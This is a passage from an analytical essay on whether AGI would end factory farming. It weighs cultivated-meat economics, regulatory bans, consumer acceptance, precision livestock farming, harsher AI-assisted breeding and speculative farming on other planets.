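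*Cultivated meat*, an independent model of costs and adoption, also finds that cost matters differently for each species. It estimates that cells cost about the same to grow whatever the animal, while the price of conventional meat varies about fivefold. Cultivated meat can therefore compete more easily with expensive meat such as beef than with cheap meat such as chicken. But cattle make up only about 0.4% of the land animals killed each year, so cultivated meat could replace all beef and leave nearly all of the others on farms. Very cheap beef might tempt some people away from chicken, which would spare many more animals. Still, we can't infer much about factory farming from a forecast that AGI will make cultivated meat competitive unless the forecast includes chicken, fish and shrimp.

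### Plants and microbes

Producers can also make meat substitutes without growing animal cells. Plant-based meat needs no bioreactor, and companies already sell it widely. According to Green Queen's *Global Sales of Plant-Based Food Grew by 3% in 2025*, people bought more plant-based meat and dairy that year, even as investors lost interest. AI could help by predicting which mixtures of plant proteins and fats will taste and feel like meat.

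Fermentation uses microbes to make food. Some companies grow fungi and sell the whole mass, while others give yeast the gene for a milk or egg protein and collect the protein it makes. Microbes multiply faster than animal cells and usually have tough cell walls, so they are easier to grow in very large tanks. In the last quarter of 2025, fermentation companies raised $113 million, three times as much as cultivated meat companies, according to Protein Production Technology's *Alternative protein funding reached US$881 million in 2025* (2026).

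Companies can also mix cultivated cells into plant protein. GFI describes research in which adding 2 to 10% cultivated beef improved the texture of pea protein, as measured by instruments. If the cells cost $40 a kilogram and the plant protein $3, a product with 10% cells would cost $6.70 a kilogram and need a tenth of the bioreactors required for pure cultivated meat.

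## Would people and governments switch to meat without animals?

A meat substitute could cost less than chicken and still spare few animals if governments banned its sale or people didn't want to eat it. Lewis Bollard raised both obstacles in August 2025, when Patel asked him whether reforming farms was only a stopgap until AGI. He expects AGI to speed up research on alternative proteins. But he said that many people who could already eat good plant-based meat want "the real thing", and he wondered whether it would still be legal to sell cultivated meat anywhere by the time AGI had perfected it.

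Patel replied that raising chickens surely couldn't outlast nanotechnology. Bollard wouldn't rule out cultivated meat becoming cheaper than factory-farmed chicken, but he didn't think it was the most likely outcome.

He thinks the end of factory farming is neither inevitable nor impossible, and says either belief leads people to see no point in fighting it. He points out that cars freed working horses, but technology has so far only expanded factory farming. He is a little more hopeful about the long run. In *What could AI mean for animals?* he argued that animals' bodies limit how efficient farming can become, while AI could arrange cells into tastier foods than evolution has produced.

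### Where companies can sell it

Cultivated meat counts as a new kind of food, so companies generally need each country's approval before they sell it. Green Queen's *Aleph Farms Secures Singapore Approval for Cultivated Beef, Targets 2027 Restaurant Launch* lists five companies with American approval, although one, Believer Meats, has closed. Vow, which launched its quail in Singapore, can now sell in Australia and New Zealand too. Singapore approved Parima's duck cells in April 2026 and a thin-cut beef steak from the Israeli company Aleph Farms a few months later.

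Approval doesn't guarantee that anyone can buy the product. Israel approved Aleph Farms' beef in 2023, but the company still hasn't launched it there, according to Just Food's *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore next year* (2026). Aleph Farms plans to start with selected restaurants in Singapore in the first half of 2027. Protein Report's *Upside Foods launches cell-cultured chicken in California restaurants* (2026) describes the newest American launch, in November 2026.

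The European Union has not yet approved any cultivated meat for people. Companies have applied to sell Parima's duck cells and a beef fat from the Dutch firm Mosa Meat. Food Ingredients First's *A very good time to invest* (2026) reports that the EU's food safety authority could give its first opinion in early 2027. Britain has so far approved cultivated meat only for pets, most recently the beef described in BusinessGreen's *Lab-grown Wagyu gets tails wagging with regulatory approval for UK pet food* (2026). GFI's *Where cultivated meat can be sold* lists at least eleven countries or regions that are reviewing further products.

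Many people in the industry consider regulatory approval their worst bottleneck. Hannah McKay, who has studied what it would take for AGI to "solve" cultivated meat, describes a 2026 conference at which most panellists chose fast-track approval over a 100,000-litre bioreactor or a massive drop in the price of growth medium. AI could speed up approval by helping companies prepare their safety evidence and officials review it. The US Food and Drug Administration says it completed its first AI-assisted scientific review in 2025.

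But the law may require a human official to make the decision, and officials have reason to be cautious because people will blame them if a food they approved turns out to be harmful. Approval in one country may also save little time in another. Mondaq's *The Emerging Regulatory Framework For Cultivated Meat In Thailand* describes guidelines under which companies could submit foreign safety reports to support an application but would still need a Thai assessment.

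Some governments are trying to make the switch easier. Britain runs a "sandbox", a programme in which regulators and companies work out how food safety rules apply to cultivated products. The programme will now last until March 2028, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Cell-Cultivated Products Sandbox extended by a year*.

### Where governments ban it

Eight American states ban the sale of cultivated meat, one more than when Bollard spoke to Patel. Stone, Christopherson and Whitest, in *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*, list permanent bans in Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska. Indiana's ban ends in June 2027, Texas's in September 2027 and South Dakota's in June 2031. Just over a fifth of Americans live in these eight states. Louisiana has also passed a ban, but it takes effect only if the US Supreme Court rules such bans constitutional.

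Upside Foods is challenging Florida's ban on cultivated meat in court. It argues that the state acted to protect its cattle industry from out-of-state competitors, that the US Constitution restricts such protection, and that remarks by the governor and the agriculture commissioner are evidence of this motive. In March 2026, an appeals court declined to suspend the ban during the case, but according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *Alternative Proteins* (2026), it didn't rule on whether the ban is constitutional. In July, Florida officials were still asking a judge to dismiss the case, according to the National Law Review's *Florida Officials Urge Federal Judge to Dismiss Constitutional Challenge to Cultivated-Meat Ban* (2026).

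Not all farmers want bans. South Dakota's cattlemen's association testified against a permanent ban on cultivated meat, and its president told reporters that cultivated products were "no competition to real beef", as News From The States reported. The governor vetoed a permanent ban before signing a five-year moratorium, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*. The president's claim may be true at today's prices. McKay thinks farm lobbies could fight harder if cultivated meat became a real competitor, and she sees no obvious way for AGI to change their minds.

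In Europe, Italy and Hungary have banned cultivated meat outright. McKay reported in March 2026 that the EU had recently stopped companies from using words such as "chicken", "beef" and "bacon" for plant-based and cultivated products, though they could still use "burger", "sausage" and "nuggets".

In 2025, Bollard feared that the whole EU might soon ban cultivated meat. That hasn't happened, but a commenter on McKay's analysis explains how opponents might get a similar result by blocking approval. Four or more governments can block an EU decision if they represent more than 35% of its population. Romania's senate has voted for a ban, and France and Austria have called for a moratorium or tighter rules. Together with Italy and Hungary, which already have bans, these countries have about 37% of the population. This may overstate their power, since the European Commission has repeatedly approved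 genetically modified crops for import when national governments were deadlocked. Another commenter points out that if the EU approved a product, its makers could use single-market rules to challenge the Italian and Hungarian bans.

Bans on this scale would slow cultivated meat but probably couldn't stop it. Places that allow it could attract the factories, jobs and tax revenue, which would make bans elsewhere more expensive to keep. American and European laws also cover only some of the world's farmed animals. China farms so many fish that its government's decisions on cultivated meat may affect more animals than Florida's.

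### What people say they would eat

Most people in the United States and Britain say they would try cultivated meat, but only about 13% say they would prefer it to ordinary meat. Bentham's Bulldog cites these figures in *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, and *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* also relies on the 13% figure.

Some of the other 87% presumably don't mind which kind of meat they eat and would buy whichever was cheaper. If 40% of people felt that way, for example, a small discount would raise cultivated meat's share from 13% to 53%. The share of people who don't mind could therefore matter more to a forecast than the share who prefer cultivated meat.

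McKay reads the limited research as showing low acceptance of cultivated meat, because people find it unnatural or worry that it isn't safe. She cites a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found that "food technology neophobia", a fear of the technology behind a food, strongly predicts rejection. People who are wary only of unfamiliar food may get used to cultivated meat after a few meals, but those who dislike the idea of growing meat in a tank could enjoy the taste and still object. We can't infer from this finding whether people who reject cultivated meat now would still reject it after their neighbours had eaten it for ten years.

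One of McKay's commenters, citing a blind tasting of Aleph Farms' product, thinks people won't care how meat is made if it looks and tastes exactly like what they usually buy. A blind tasting is good evidence about flavour, but it hides how the meat was made, which is what puts people off. Shoppers would see a label. More than 20 American states have labelling laws for alternative proteins, and when Indiana's ban expires, cultivated meat there will have to carry the words "This is an imitation meat product."

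Surveys could underestimate how willing people would be to eat cultivated meat, because hardly anyone who answers them has tried it. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people generally saw little use for computers before they had them. Surveys could also overestimate that willingness, because it is easy to say you would try something. McKay compares cultivated meat to genetically modified food, which many people still distrust despite the scientific case for it. She warns that if AGI filled supermarkets with cultivated meat within a year or two, sceptics could say that companies were pushing it on the public before anyone knew the long-term effects.

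In November 2026, FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* listed halal compliance, safety and trust among the remaining hurdles. AI could help companies tailor their messages to each kind of customer, but the conventional meat industry could use the same tools and has far more money.

Shoppers may matter less than these arguments assume, because food companies decide what goes into a nugget or a ready meal. Some commenters expect meat companies to welcome a product that needs no slaughterhouses or antibiotics and can't catch bird flu. According to one of them, Bruce Friedrich, the founder of GFI, argues in his book *Meat* that large meat companies have little money tied up in farms and so could switch without losing much. Such a switch is plausible for processed food, where few people ask about each ingredient, but less so for steak.

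### When both kinds of meat cost almost nothing

An AGI that made cultivated meat cheap would probably make animal meat cheaper too, and it might make people much richer. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* asks what a millionaire would do if a year's supply of animal meat cost $10 and a year's supply of cultivated meat cost $10.25. The 25 cents wouldn't matter to her, so she would eat whichever she liked more. The same would be true if cultivated meat were cheaper.

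One of McKay's commenters uses the same 25 cents to argue the opposite. He says that if two equivalent packages of meat differ in price by a quarter, people will typically buy the cheaper one. Both claims can be true, because his shopper thinks the two products are the same and the millionaire might not. If most people come to see cultivated meat as ordinary meat, even a tiny price advantage could be decisive. Otherwise, price would hardly matter in a rich society, and people would choose by taste and tradition.

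Matt Reardon thinks tradition wouldn't keep people farming animals once they had far more efficient ways to live, because that would take a "pathological obsession" with it. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* replies that people have many such attachments, and that what Reardon calls efficient would seem weird to most of them. Someone who loves the idea of a happy animal in a meadow might not change their mind because a very intelligent AI told them that cultivated meat was identical, and might just find an AI that agreed with them.

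Cultivated meat would have a better chance if it were clearly superior to ordinary meat. A commenter on *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* imagines chefs designing a steak's fat and muscle fibres to suit the way they plan to cook it. Friedrich suggests in a comment that cultivated meat could be sold as cleaner, free of salmonella and drug residues. Someone replied that AI would largely solve those problems for ordinary meat too, and that few people had been won over by this pitch. A new flavour or texture seems more promising, because farmers couldn't easily copy it.

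Wealth could also help animals that stay on farms. Farmers treat animals badly largely because treating them well costs money. As people get richer, they spend more on food but a smaller share of their income (Engel's law), so they could more easily afford better conditions for animals. If AGI were certain to halve the suffering of every farmed animal, that would count as much in calculating the effect of a delay as a 50% chance that it ended animal farming.

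But the cost is already small for many of the people who eat the meat. Someone who eats 25 kilograms of chicken a year at the European price of €2.92 a kilogram would pay about €37 more a year if decent treatment raised the price by half. That is 0.12% of an income of €30,000, and it would be 0.012% of an income ten times as large. People don't insist on paying the extra now, so they may not insist on it when they are richer. Bollard doubts that an industry unwilling to pay for fire sprinklers will buy AI sensors for the animals' benefit. Advocates would probably still need to win laws or corporate pledges, although their opponents would find it harder to complain about the cost.

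McKay warns that if AGI made people rich before cultivated meat was widely available and familiar, they might buy more meat from animals, and the number of farmed animals could grow faster than it does today.

### Three calculations

Two forecasts and one illustration each combine these considerations into a single number. The three have more in common than their very different results suggest.

| | The technology works | Governments allow it | People choose it | Combined |
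|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog | 80% | No separate figure | 70% | 56% |
| *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* | 80% | No separate figure | 40% | 32% |
| McKay's illustration | 95% × 85% = 81% | 50% × 40% = 20% | 70% | 11% |

McKay gives the science a 95% chance of success and affordable manufacturing an 85% chance. She supposes a 50% chance that regulators speed up, a 40% chance that political opposition eases, and a 70% chance that consumers accept the product. She says these numbers are examples, not her prediction.

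Her figures for technology and consumers are almost the same as Bentham's Bulldog's. Without the two steps about government, her estimate would be 57% instead of 11%, so law and politics account for the whole gap between her estimate and Bentham's Bulldog's 56%. The gap between 56% and 32% comes entirely from different estimates of how many people would choose cultivated meat. None of the three is very pessimistic about the technology.

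They also forecast slightly different events. Bentham's Bulldog estimates the chance that cultivated meat displaces factory farming. The 40% in *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* is the chance that animal-free methods supply most meat, which could still leave a great many animals on farms. If people ate twice as much meat as now and 60% of it was animal-free, farms would still produce 80% as much meat as they do today.

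Factory farming could also end without cultivated meat. Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that it ends eventually by any route, which leaves only four percentage points for routes other than cultivated meat. That seems low given his own example of moral change. Following the philosopher William MacAskill, he argues that the end of slavery depended largely on campaigners' moral appeals, while slavery was still very profitable. He says the British government spent about 40% of a year's budget on compensating slave owners.

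### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. McKay treats her five steps as roughly independent and acknowledges that this isn't quite right. A government that drops its opposition to cultivated meat would probably also tell its regulators to hurry. If regulators sped up in every case where opposition eased, the chance of both would be 40% instead of 20%, and the chance of all five steps would rise from 11% to 23%.

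If all five steps tended to succeed or fail together, the result could be as high as 40%, the chance of the least likely step. But McKay suggests that quick progress in manufacturing might provoke more political opposition, which could put the true figure below 11%. Her five numbers are consistent with any result between zero and 40%.

Multiplication also treats each step as if it had only one chance. One of McKay's commenters expects a back and forth of bans and reversals until the law settles down. Legislators in Texas and Indiana will have to decide in 2027 whether to renew their bans, and South Dakota's will face the same choice by 2031. If political opposition has a 40% chance of easing at each attempt, and three attempts are independent, the chance that it eases at least once is

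1 − 0.6³ = 78%

That alone would double McKay's result to 22%. Treating the attempts as independent is generous, since whatever made one fail may well make the next fail, and a later government can bring a ban back. Retries also take years, during which animals stay on farms.

McKay is asking whether farming would end soon after AGI, and her regulatory step belongs in that estimate. It may not belong in an estimate of whether farming *ever* ends, because slow regulators still approve some products, as Singapore, Israel and the United States have shown. Removing the step doubles her result to 23%.

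Voters and regulators could also start changing their minds before AGI arrives. The more the end of animal farming has to wait for them, the less an earlier AGI would speed it up.

### Would today's laws and tastes outlast AGI?

In *The future will be weirder than that*, Michael Dickens objects to the whole approach. He thinks McKay describes a world where AI does almost everything better than most people but politics and the economy have hardly changed, and he finds this very hard to believe. Even if AI stopped improving once it matched the top 1% of humans, companies could run endless cheap copies of it, and he expects nearly everyone would lose their jobs. He doubts that the present system of government would survive that. AI might also replace the regulators, in which case we couldn't predict anything from their current habits.

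McKay says she left out political upheaval because existing institutions allow analysis that people can act on. Dickens answers that predicting no change is still a prediction. If nobody can foresee what politics will look like after AGI, he would rather she said so than assumed today's politics will continue. He suggests assuming instead that the first AGI becomes a world government whose values come from a written constitution. He thinks this is also unlikely, but more likely than AGI leaving institutions as they are, and easier to analyse because analysts would only have to study the constitution.

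McKay accepts that most of her conclusions would fail if superintelligence followed soon after AGI, but she thinks institutions and tastes may persist at least for a while. Societies might insist that humans make the final decisions, out of habit or because people prefer it, and consumers might want the traditional food they know and trust, however rich they become. She claims only that this is likely enough to plan for.

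Dickens's objection is strongest against the steps about government. An upheaval as large as the one he describes could eliminate legislatures and food agencies or make them irrelevant. Food preferences don't depend on those institutions in the same way, and people have kept theirs through wars and revolutions. Someone who agrees with Dickens about governments but thinks people will still choose their own food could remove McKay's two government steps, which gives 57% with her figure for consumers, or 32% with the more pessimistic 40%.

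Dickens also expects AGI to shape the future, either by ruling directly or by doing nearly all the work for the humans who rule. If he is right, the fate of farmed animals would depend on the values of the AI or of the people it served, and those survey numbers from today's shoppers would be a poor guide to either.

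## Could AI make farming harsher or spread it to other planets?

If people keep eating animals after AGI arrives, farmers might use it to crowd animals more tightly, push their bodies harder, or farm new species, and people might eventually take farms to other planets. The formula for the harm of delay left out these possibilities because it assumed that nothing changes for animals unless farming ends. The evidence about farms on Earth comes from tools that some farmers already use, which are much simpler than AGI, and almost everything about farming on other planets is speculation.

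### How precision livestock farming works

Precision livestock farming uses sensors, cameras and software to monitor and manage farmed animals. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch describe the usual design in *The dangers of AI farming*. Sensors send readings to a central program, which checks them for signs of trouble and alerts the farmer or adjusts the equipment itself.

Cameras record how animals walk, stand and spread out, and software trained on labelled images detects limps or wounds. Microphones pick up distress calls. Cows can wear collars or ear tags that record movement, because a change in how long a cow walks, rests or chews can be an early sign of illness. Other sensors measure temperature, humidity and gases such as ammonia so the system can adjust the ventilation. Some feeders mix a ration for each cow based on her records. A milking robot lets a cow walk into a stall, milks her and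 lets her out.

Attention to individual animals makes most sense for cows, which live for years. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch doubt that it will ever be common for fish or for meat chickens, which farmers slaughter by six weeks of age. Software on those farms will mostly track group averages.

### How many farms use it

Automation has gone furthest in dairy farming. In 2023, 19% of large US dairy farms used milking robots, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (2024). Among livestock farms, 12% of large ones and 1% of small ones used wearable sensors. About half of the farmers who had bought wearables gave higher yields as a reason, and 77% of those with milking robots wanted to save labour.

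Robots milked the cows that produced 6% of American milk in 2021, up from 4% in 2016. The biggest dairies have held back because they would have to rebuild their milking parlours and already spend little on labour per unit of milk, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Robotic milking gains ground, especially among midsized dairies*. Of the 53 Italian dairy farms surveyed in *Smart Enough?*, 28 used collar sensors, though a sample that small is weak evidence about Italian dairy farms in general.

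Chickens make up most of the farmed animals on land, but chicken farms are well behind and have so far barely used these tools. *Integrated Welfare Monitoring in Laying Hens* (Willems, Canon and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that classed 96% of the poultry systems it found as prototypes. Farmers doubt that the equipment will pay for itself, and they worry about maintenance and about who will own the data. Adoption can also fall, as it did on dairy farms, where the use of health monitoring dropped by 6 percentage points after a surge in 2025, according to Dairy Herd Management's *Data Fatigue*.

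### What the sensors can detect

In tests, the software often works well. Hung cites a study in which a model trained to find dead hens on a commercial egg farm reached an average precision of 99.7%, a score that accounts for both false alarms and missed birds. *Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare* gives accuracies of 84 to 100% for detecting lameness and disease in chickens, but describes most of this work as still experimental. According to *Swine veterinarians' awareness, attitudes, and intention to recommend precision livestock farming technologies*, validated tools for pigs can detect early signs of lameness, respiratory disease, heat stress and tail biting.

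Pastorelli, Iacono and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare*, reviewed 144 studies of farmed mammals and poultry. They found that cameras become less accurate in crowded pens, where animals block the view of one another's legs and wounds. This is a serious weakness because crowding causes many welfare problems. None of the studies used the technology to examine how farms use antibiotics and similar drugs, so there is little direct evidence that earlier detection will reduce drug use.

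Researchers have also neglected some problems. Willems and colleagues reviewed 611 articles on laying hens and found that feather pecking got most of the attention, while far fewer articles dealt with piling, in which hens crowd on top of one another and may smother. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez titled *Lewis Bollard on the 7 most promising ways to end factory farming*, Bollard gives piling as an example of what AI could prevent. Birds pile up when something frightens them, there is almost never anyone in the barn to notice, and the farmer loses money on every bird that dies.

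Accurate software can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a barn holds 20,000 birds, 200 of them are lame, and the software classifies 95% of both lame and healthy birds correctly. It will flag 190 lame birds and 990 healthy ones, so only 16% of its alerts will be right. A farmer who checks them all will waste a lot of time. The obvious remedy is to make the software less sensitive, but then it will miss more lame birds. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch worry that companies will do this for problems that cost them little, such as lameness in a single chicken, while watching closely for bird flu.

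Finding a problem helps an animal only if someone then treats the animal or kills it humanely. McFadden and Raff (2026) found in *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* that dairies with precision technology spend less on veterinary care and medicine. Their cows may be healthier or may get less treatment, and we can't tell which from the spending figures alone.

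### Better for each animal and worse overall?

Brown (2024), in *Animal advocates should campaign to restrict AI precision livestock farming*, is unsure whether the technology will make the average animal better or worse off. He is more confident that it will increase the number of farmed animals, and expects this to make the overall effect bad. Farmers generally buy equipment that lowers their costs. Lower costs reduce meat prices, so people buy more.

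Whether total suffering rises depends on how the two effects compare:

total suffering = number of animals × average suffering per animal

Suppose, using invented figures, that precision farming cuts the price of chicken by 10% and people buy 7% more of it. Total suffering then falls only if the average chicken suffers at least 6.5% less. That is a modest improvement, so Brown's conclusion depends on how much the technology improves the animals' lives and not on lower prices alone. Nobody has measured that improvement across a whole industry.

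Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch are pessimistic for a different reason, because they think AI will help the worst kinds of farm most. Where meat chickens are kept in cages stacked four high, workers have to climb through foul air to look for sick and dead birds, so automatic monitoring saves more labour there than on a free-range farm. Manufacturers already advertise "high-tech" cages. If cages become cheaper to run than cage-free barns, they could take more of the market.

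In that case, every kind of farm could improve while the average animal became worse off. Suppose a chicken suffers 20 units in a barn and 40 in a cage, and half of all chickens live in each. The average is 30. If monitoring reduces suffering by a tenth in both systems, but 80% of chickens now live in cages, the average becomes

0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 36 = 32.4

The American dairy industry provides some evidence that technology favours large farms. According to McFadden and Raff, half of the country's dairy cows lived in herds of more than 80 in 1987, and in herds of more than 1,300 by 2017. The average cost of producing milk falls sharply as herds grow, partly because large farms use precision tools more. The researchers estimate that farms using at least two classes of these tools earn 13% higher net returns. But bigger herds don't necessarily mean more cows in total, because farms with the technology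 also get more milk from each cow, so the country may need fewer of them.

Optimists reply that sensors detect suffering that people now miss. Berckmans (2026), in *Precision livestock farming*, argues that animal welfare is very important for efficiency, since a sick or frightened animal turns less of its feed into meat or milk. This is true of many diseases, but Undark's *AI Won't Fix Animal Agriculture*, an opinion piece by advocates, points out that respiratory illness is common on pig farms and hasn't stopped them being productive. Farmers have a financial reason to prevent suffering when it costs them more than the treatment.

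A better argument for the technology is that it could help enforce welfare law. English inspectors visit fewer than one farm in forty each year, whereas sensors record conditions every day. If the law required farms to share those records, inspectors could go first to the farms with the most lame or dying animals. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch propose similar rules, under which companies would have to publish the welfare problems their systems find and how they respond, and regulators could hold companies responsible for ignoring any problems. Companies could not make a sensor less sensitive to avoid false alarms, or use AI to justify crowding animals more tightly or switching to cages.

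Other advocates refuse to support precision livestock farming. Tucker-Davis (2025), in *Why Promoting Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) is a Strategic Mistake*, argues that promoting these tools entrenches factory farming, even if some animals benefit in the short term. Brown suggests campaigning to restrict the tools on industrial farms. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch think a complete ban would be unenforceable, because nobody could draw a clear line between farming with AI and farming with ordinary computers.

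The optimists are probably right about what the technology could do under strict rules, but few places have them. The United States, for example, has no federal limit on how tightly farmers can pack their animals. Without strict rules, more crowding seems at least as likely as better care. Delaying AGI would do little to prevent that crowding, because the tools already exist or need only modest improvements.

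### Pushing animals' bodies further

AGI could have a larger effect through breeding and management. Bollard told Rodriguez that the main limit on factory farming today is how far farmers can push the animals' biology. A bird that grows too fast dies before slaughter and earns nothing. He said AI could remove this limit by modelling every possible change and finding those that keep the animals alive.

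Rodriguez suggested an example that Bollard agreed was what he had in mind. A breeder might use AI to design a much fatter chicken with slightly stronger legs. The bird would develop heart disease at 30 days, but this wouldn't matter to the farmer, who would kill it at 28. Losses from early deaths now give breeders some reason to care about the animals' health. That reason would weaken if AI could predict exactly how much damage a body can take before slaughter.

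No one has shown that this has happened yet, and breeders would still have to raise and test each generation of birds. But a new breed could spread quickly because, according to Bollard, two companies supply the genetics for meat chickens in almost every country. This concentration could also help animals if governments or large buyers insisted on healthier breeds, since only two companies would have to change.

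Bollard also mentions a Microsoft application for shrimp farms that reportedly raised the yield from the same space by 50%. He infers that the farm packed the shrimp closer together, which is possible. But about half of farmed shrimp die before slaughter, so a farm could get the same increase without stocking more animals if it raised survival from 50% to 75%. The yield alone doesn't show whether the shrimp were worse off.

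AI might still make factory farming worse for animals. If meat chickens are a quarter of the way down to the worst state they can experience, as in the earlier calculation, their suffering could quadruple. An Undark article says it would be hard for factory farms to do worse on welfare than they do now, but Tucker-Davis calls this kind of view overly optimistic and cites 26-storey pig farms in China that use AI.

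Harsher breeding would also make it harder for cultivated meat to compete, which would weaken the hope Bollard expressed in *What could AI mean for animals?*.

These possibilities weaken the case for hurrying. If AGI were equally likely to end factory farming or to double the suffering that farming causes, bringing AGI forward would not help farmed animals on average.

### New kinds of farmed animal

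AI could supply the skill needed to farm an unfamiliar species. Better Origin, a British startup, developed an insect farm that fits in a shipping container. The owner adds food waste, and AI controls the feeding, the growth and the "harvest". Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch point out that the owner doesn't need to know anything about the animals inside, because engineers can fix problems remotely. Plant Based News' *AI Caught In 'Tug-Of-War' Between Animal Agriculture And Advocacy* describes a similar product for shrimp, Atarraya's "shrimpbox".

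Automation like this could bring animal farming to places without a suitable climate, coastline or experienced workers. It could also revive insect farming, where many companies have failed. The animals best suited to a sealed box are small and fast-growing, so even a modest amount of food would require very many of them. They are also the animals whose sentience is most uncertain. If they suffer, this may be the worst effect AI could have on farming on Earth.

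### 8 × 10⁴⁶ animals

In *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that farming will spread through space by default unless something replaces it first. He takes an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord that humanity could reach 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, and supposes that each has 1,000 planets, including artificial ones. Each planet kills about 80 billion land animals a year, roughly as many as Earth does now, and this continues for a trillion years. With the lowest number of stars, the total is

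10²¹ stars × 10³ planets × 8 × 10¹⁰ animals a year × 10¹² years = 8 × 10⁴⁶ animals

Using the highest number of stars gives a total of 8 × 10⁴⁸, and farmed fish would add more. The arithmetic is right, but every figure in it is open to doubt. For instance, stars like the Sun shine for only about ten billion years, so farming for a trillion years would require dimmer, longer-lived stars or another energy source. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the total.

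| Assumption | His figure | Lower figure | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars reached | 10²¹ | 10¹¹ (roughly our own galaxy) | 8 × 10³⁶ |
| Planets per star | 1,000 | 1 | 8 × 10⁴³ |
| Land animals killed per planet each year | 80 billion | 800 million | 8 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Years of farming | 1 trillion | 1 million | 8 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Share of planets that farm as Earth does | All | One in a million | 8 × 10⁴⁰ |

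The number of stars increases the total more than any other factor. Even the smallest total in the table equals the number of land animals people would kill on Earth in about 10²⁶ years at the present rate. Only the last assumption could realistically reduce the total to zero, if no settlers farmed animals. The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether people settle other planets and raise animals there for meat.

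Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 50% chance that factory farming will spread to other planets. This is a personal guess, and it seems to assume that biological humans will settle space on a large scale.

A commenter on the essay says some people are already working on farms for space. Lunar Hatch is a project to raise sea bass on the Moon, and Chinese researchers are reportedly also studying fish farming in space. The European Space Agency has looked at insects as food for astronauts. These are studies of how to feed small crews, though the commenter calls them all factory farming. They show that space agencies will consider animals as food in space, and that the first candidates are small animals. They are weak evidence about what people will eat on other planets in a thousand years.

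### Why farming might stay on Earth

Matt Reardon objects that people able to settle the galaxy after an intelligence explosion could get much more for themselves by using its matter and energy in other ways than by making planets habitable for biological humans they would never meet.

Some physical facts support him. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and even 1,000 planets like it would catch less than a millionth. A civilisation that wanted energy would build solar collectors around the star instead. Bostrom's estimates in *Astronomical Waste* imply that the same group of stars could support about 10¹⁵ times as many simulated people as biological ones, so settlers who wanted to create as many lives as possible would have little use for farmland.

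The settlers might not be human either. Robots don't need air or food, and they can spend thousands of years travelling between stars. If AGI sends robotic probes ahead to build computers that run digital minds, nobody there will need to eat. Whoever launched the probes would decide what the probes built, so what shoppers want today might hardly matter, especially if Dickens is right that today's institutions won't survive AGI.

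Early human settlements on the Moon or Mars would also have practical reasons to avoid livestock. They would be short of water, space and workers, and an animal eats more food than it provides. They would also be too small for the economies of scale that make factory farming cheap on Earth. Settlers could grow plants and microbes and import what they lacked. If they did farm animals, fish and insects would be more practical than cattle because they need less feed and room.

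Cultivated meat wouldn't necessarily replace animals in such a settlement. A bioreactor needs sterile conditions, purified ingredients and spare parts, whereas animals grow and reproduce without them. Importing meat would avoid farms in space but increase the number on Earth. Settlements could also change what they eat as they grow larger and richer.

Given these arguments, the chance of a galaxy full of ordinary factory farms seems far below 50%. They are reasons to expect farming to be rare in space, but they don't rule it out.

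### Why it might spread anyway

Reardon assumes that settlers will want efficiency, but some might leave Earth to live in a traditional way, with familiar animals and food. Even if only one in a million planets farmed as Earth does, the total would still be 8 × 10⁴⁰ animals. People who abolished farming on Earth would also have trouble persuading or stopping distant settlers, because a message can take twenty minutes to reach Mars and takes years to reach another star.

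Bentham's Bulldog argues that even a 10% chance of farming spreading to other star systems would be a moral emergency. Using his total of 8 × 10⁴⁶ animals, a 10% chance gives an expected 8 × 10⁴⁵, and a one-in-a-billion chance still gives 8 × 10³⁷. Anyone who judges risks only by multiplying probability by the number of animals has to treat this one as far more important than all the farming on Earth.

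The same method gives little guidance about when AGI should arrive. Bringing AGI forward by a year would spare at most about 88 billion land animals at the current rate. If hurrying raised the chance of 8 × 10⁴⁶ farmed animals by one part in 10³⁵, the expected harm would be 800 billion animals, about nine times as large. Lowering the chance by the same amount would bring an equally large expected benefit. Nobody can estimate such a small change or tell whether hurrying would raise or lower the chance. Numbers this large are a good reason to look for ways to make a future with farms less likely, such as laws that forbid taking livestock into space, but they aren't evidence that either hurrying or delaying AGI would help.

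Another reply is that if digital minds can feel, and vastly outnumber biological ones, their welfare will probably matter far more than that of any farmed animals left in space. Bentham's Bulldog would still see factory farming as a bad sign for them, since a society that shows no compassion for animals might not show any for digital minds. But if only biological minds are conscious, computers would have no welfare, however many there were, and even a few farming planets could account for most of the suffering in the galaxy.

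That possibility would also affect who settles space. People who believed a digital copy of themselves would feel nothing would have a strong reason to stay biological, and they would still need food. Reardon's argument is therefore weakest in the case where farmed animals would matter most.

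## Would an AGI that serves humans treat animals well?

If AGI becomes as powerful as Dickens expects, what happens to animals will depend on the values it acts on. Alignment researchers mostly try to make AI safe for humans. During the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), from 23 to 29 March, users debated and voted on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals."

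Anyone who logged in could vote by moving a slider, according to *Announcing*, the post that introduced the debate. Tremlett (2026) collected the voters' reasons in *AGI & Animals*, where one participant, Steven Rouk, described the final result as a slight majority for "disagree". He saw clusters of people who mostly disagreed or slightly agreed, and a large gap where people who mostly agreed would have been. The voters were effective altruists who chose to take part, so their reasons are more useful than the totals.

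### Did earlier technology help animals?

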